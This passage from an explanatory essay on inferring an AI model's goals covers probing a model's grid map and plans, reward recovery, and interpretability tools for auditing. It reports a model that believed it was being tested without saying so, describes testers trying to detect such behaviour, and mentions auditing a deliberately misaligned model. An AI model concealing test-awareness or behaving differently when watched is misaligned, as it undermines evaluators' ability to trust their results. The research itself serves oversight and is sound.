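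Arghal and colleagues combined the two kinds of evidence. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, a written map of a grid and had it move to a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 and from open spaces to mazes. The model chose worse moves on larger and more crowded grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, as we would expect of an agent heading for a goal.

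Useless objects did affect the model's behaviour. When a grid contained a key but no door to open, the model picked the key up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and only one had a useless key, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from games that keys mean progress. An observer who inferred a reward from these moves might conclude that the model values keys.

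To see how the model represented the grid, they trained a small network, called a probe, to predict what was in each square from the model's activations. The probe was right about 70% of the time and located the agent and the goal to within two squares on average. They then compared the model's moves with the best moves on this decoded map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded one. This suggests that many mistakes came from a faulty picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Behaviour alone could not have shown this, because a wrong move can come from either a false belief or a different preference.

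However, the probe also makes errors. Arghal and colleagues trained it to reproduce the true grid, so a wrong square on the decoded map may be the model's mistake or the probe's. The model's moves fit the decoded map slightly worse than the true grid, with 82.5% of moves optimal on the decoded map and about 87% on the true one. They should fit the decoded map better if it accurately records the model's beliefs. Arghal and colleagues attribute the worse fit to limiting the probe to one location each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several candidate locations, the moves fit the decoded map better than the true grid, but partly because more candidates make more moves count as optimal.

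They also decoded the model's plans. A probe predicted the model's next move 42% of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66% of the time afterwards. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7% of the time, about 70 times better than chance. Information about the grid became harder to decode after the reasoning, with accuracy falling from 75% to 60%.

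The probe results don't prove that the model uses the information the probes found. To test that, Arghal and colleagues altered the activations. Changing a single layer at the positions where they had read the map had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they altered all the layers at once, either at the words describing the grid or just before the move. They regard the question of whether the model uses this information as open. The prompt also stated the goal, so the study shows that a model can represent a goal it has been given, but not that researchers can discover a goal they don't already know.

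### Missing data or new assumptions

A physicist who knows the reflection coefficient and the bound-state energies needs only the norming constants to recover the potential. Evidence from inside a model could play the same role only if someone knew exactly what information was missing and how to read it.

The missing part of the training reward is the term β log Z(x) for each prompt. PPO, the training method that Patel and colleagues used, normally trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate the total reward still to come. If that total includes the penalty and training has reached the optimum, an accurate critic's estimate for a prompt is β log Z(x). An auditor with such a critic could therefore recover the full training reward and compare it across prompts, but this would still not show what the system pursues.

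The signal z in Santos-Grueiro's theorem is another well-defined gap. If testers could tell when a model thinks it is being tested, they could give more weight to the runs in which it does not. The method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) may help. One network describes an activation in words, another tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone, and training rewards accurate rebuilding. When the researchers used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Other methods supported the finding.

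But the training does not explicitly reward true descriptions. If the first network wrote "calm" whenever the model was suspicious, and the second learned to read "calm" as suspicion, they would reconstruct the activations just as accurately. Both networks start as copies of the model being described, which should favour the ordinary meanings of words but does not guarantee them. So the auditor faces a new inverse problem, inferring meanings from activations, and must again ask whether the solution is unique.

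Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand neural networks completely and towards safety work that can produce results within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). In December 2025, Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar change at Google DeepMind. Translating activations into text has proved workable, and Anthropic already uses it in monitoring, but its interpretability team does not consider such tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The need for them is growing because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

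Researchers can test a tool by giving a model a known flaw and seeing whether the tool helps find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a deliberately misaligned model. AI agents that could read the tool's descriptions investigated the model more successfully than agents that couldn't, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had caused the misalignment. An auditor who relies on the same tool for an ordinary model has to assume that values nobody planted leave the same kind of traces as planted ones.
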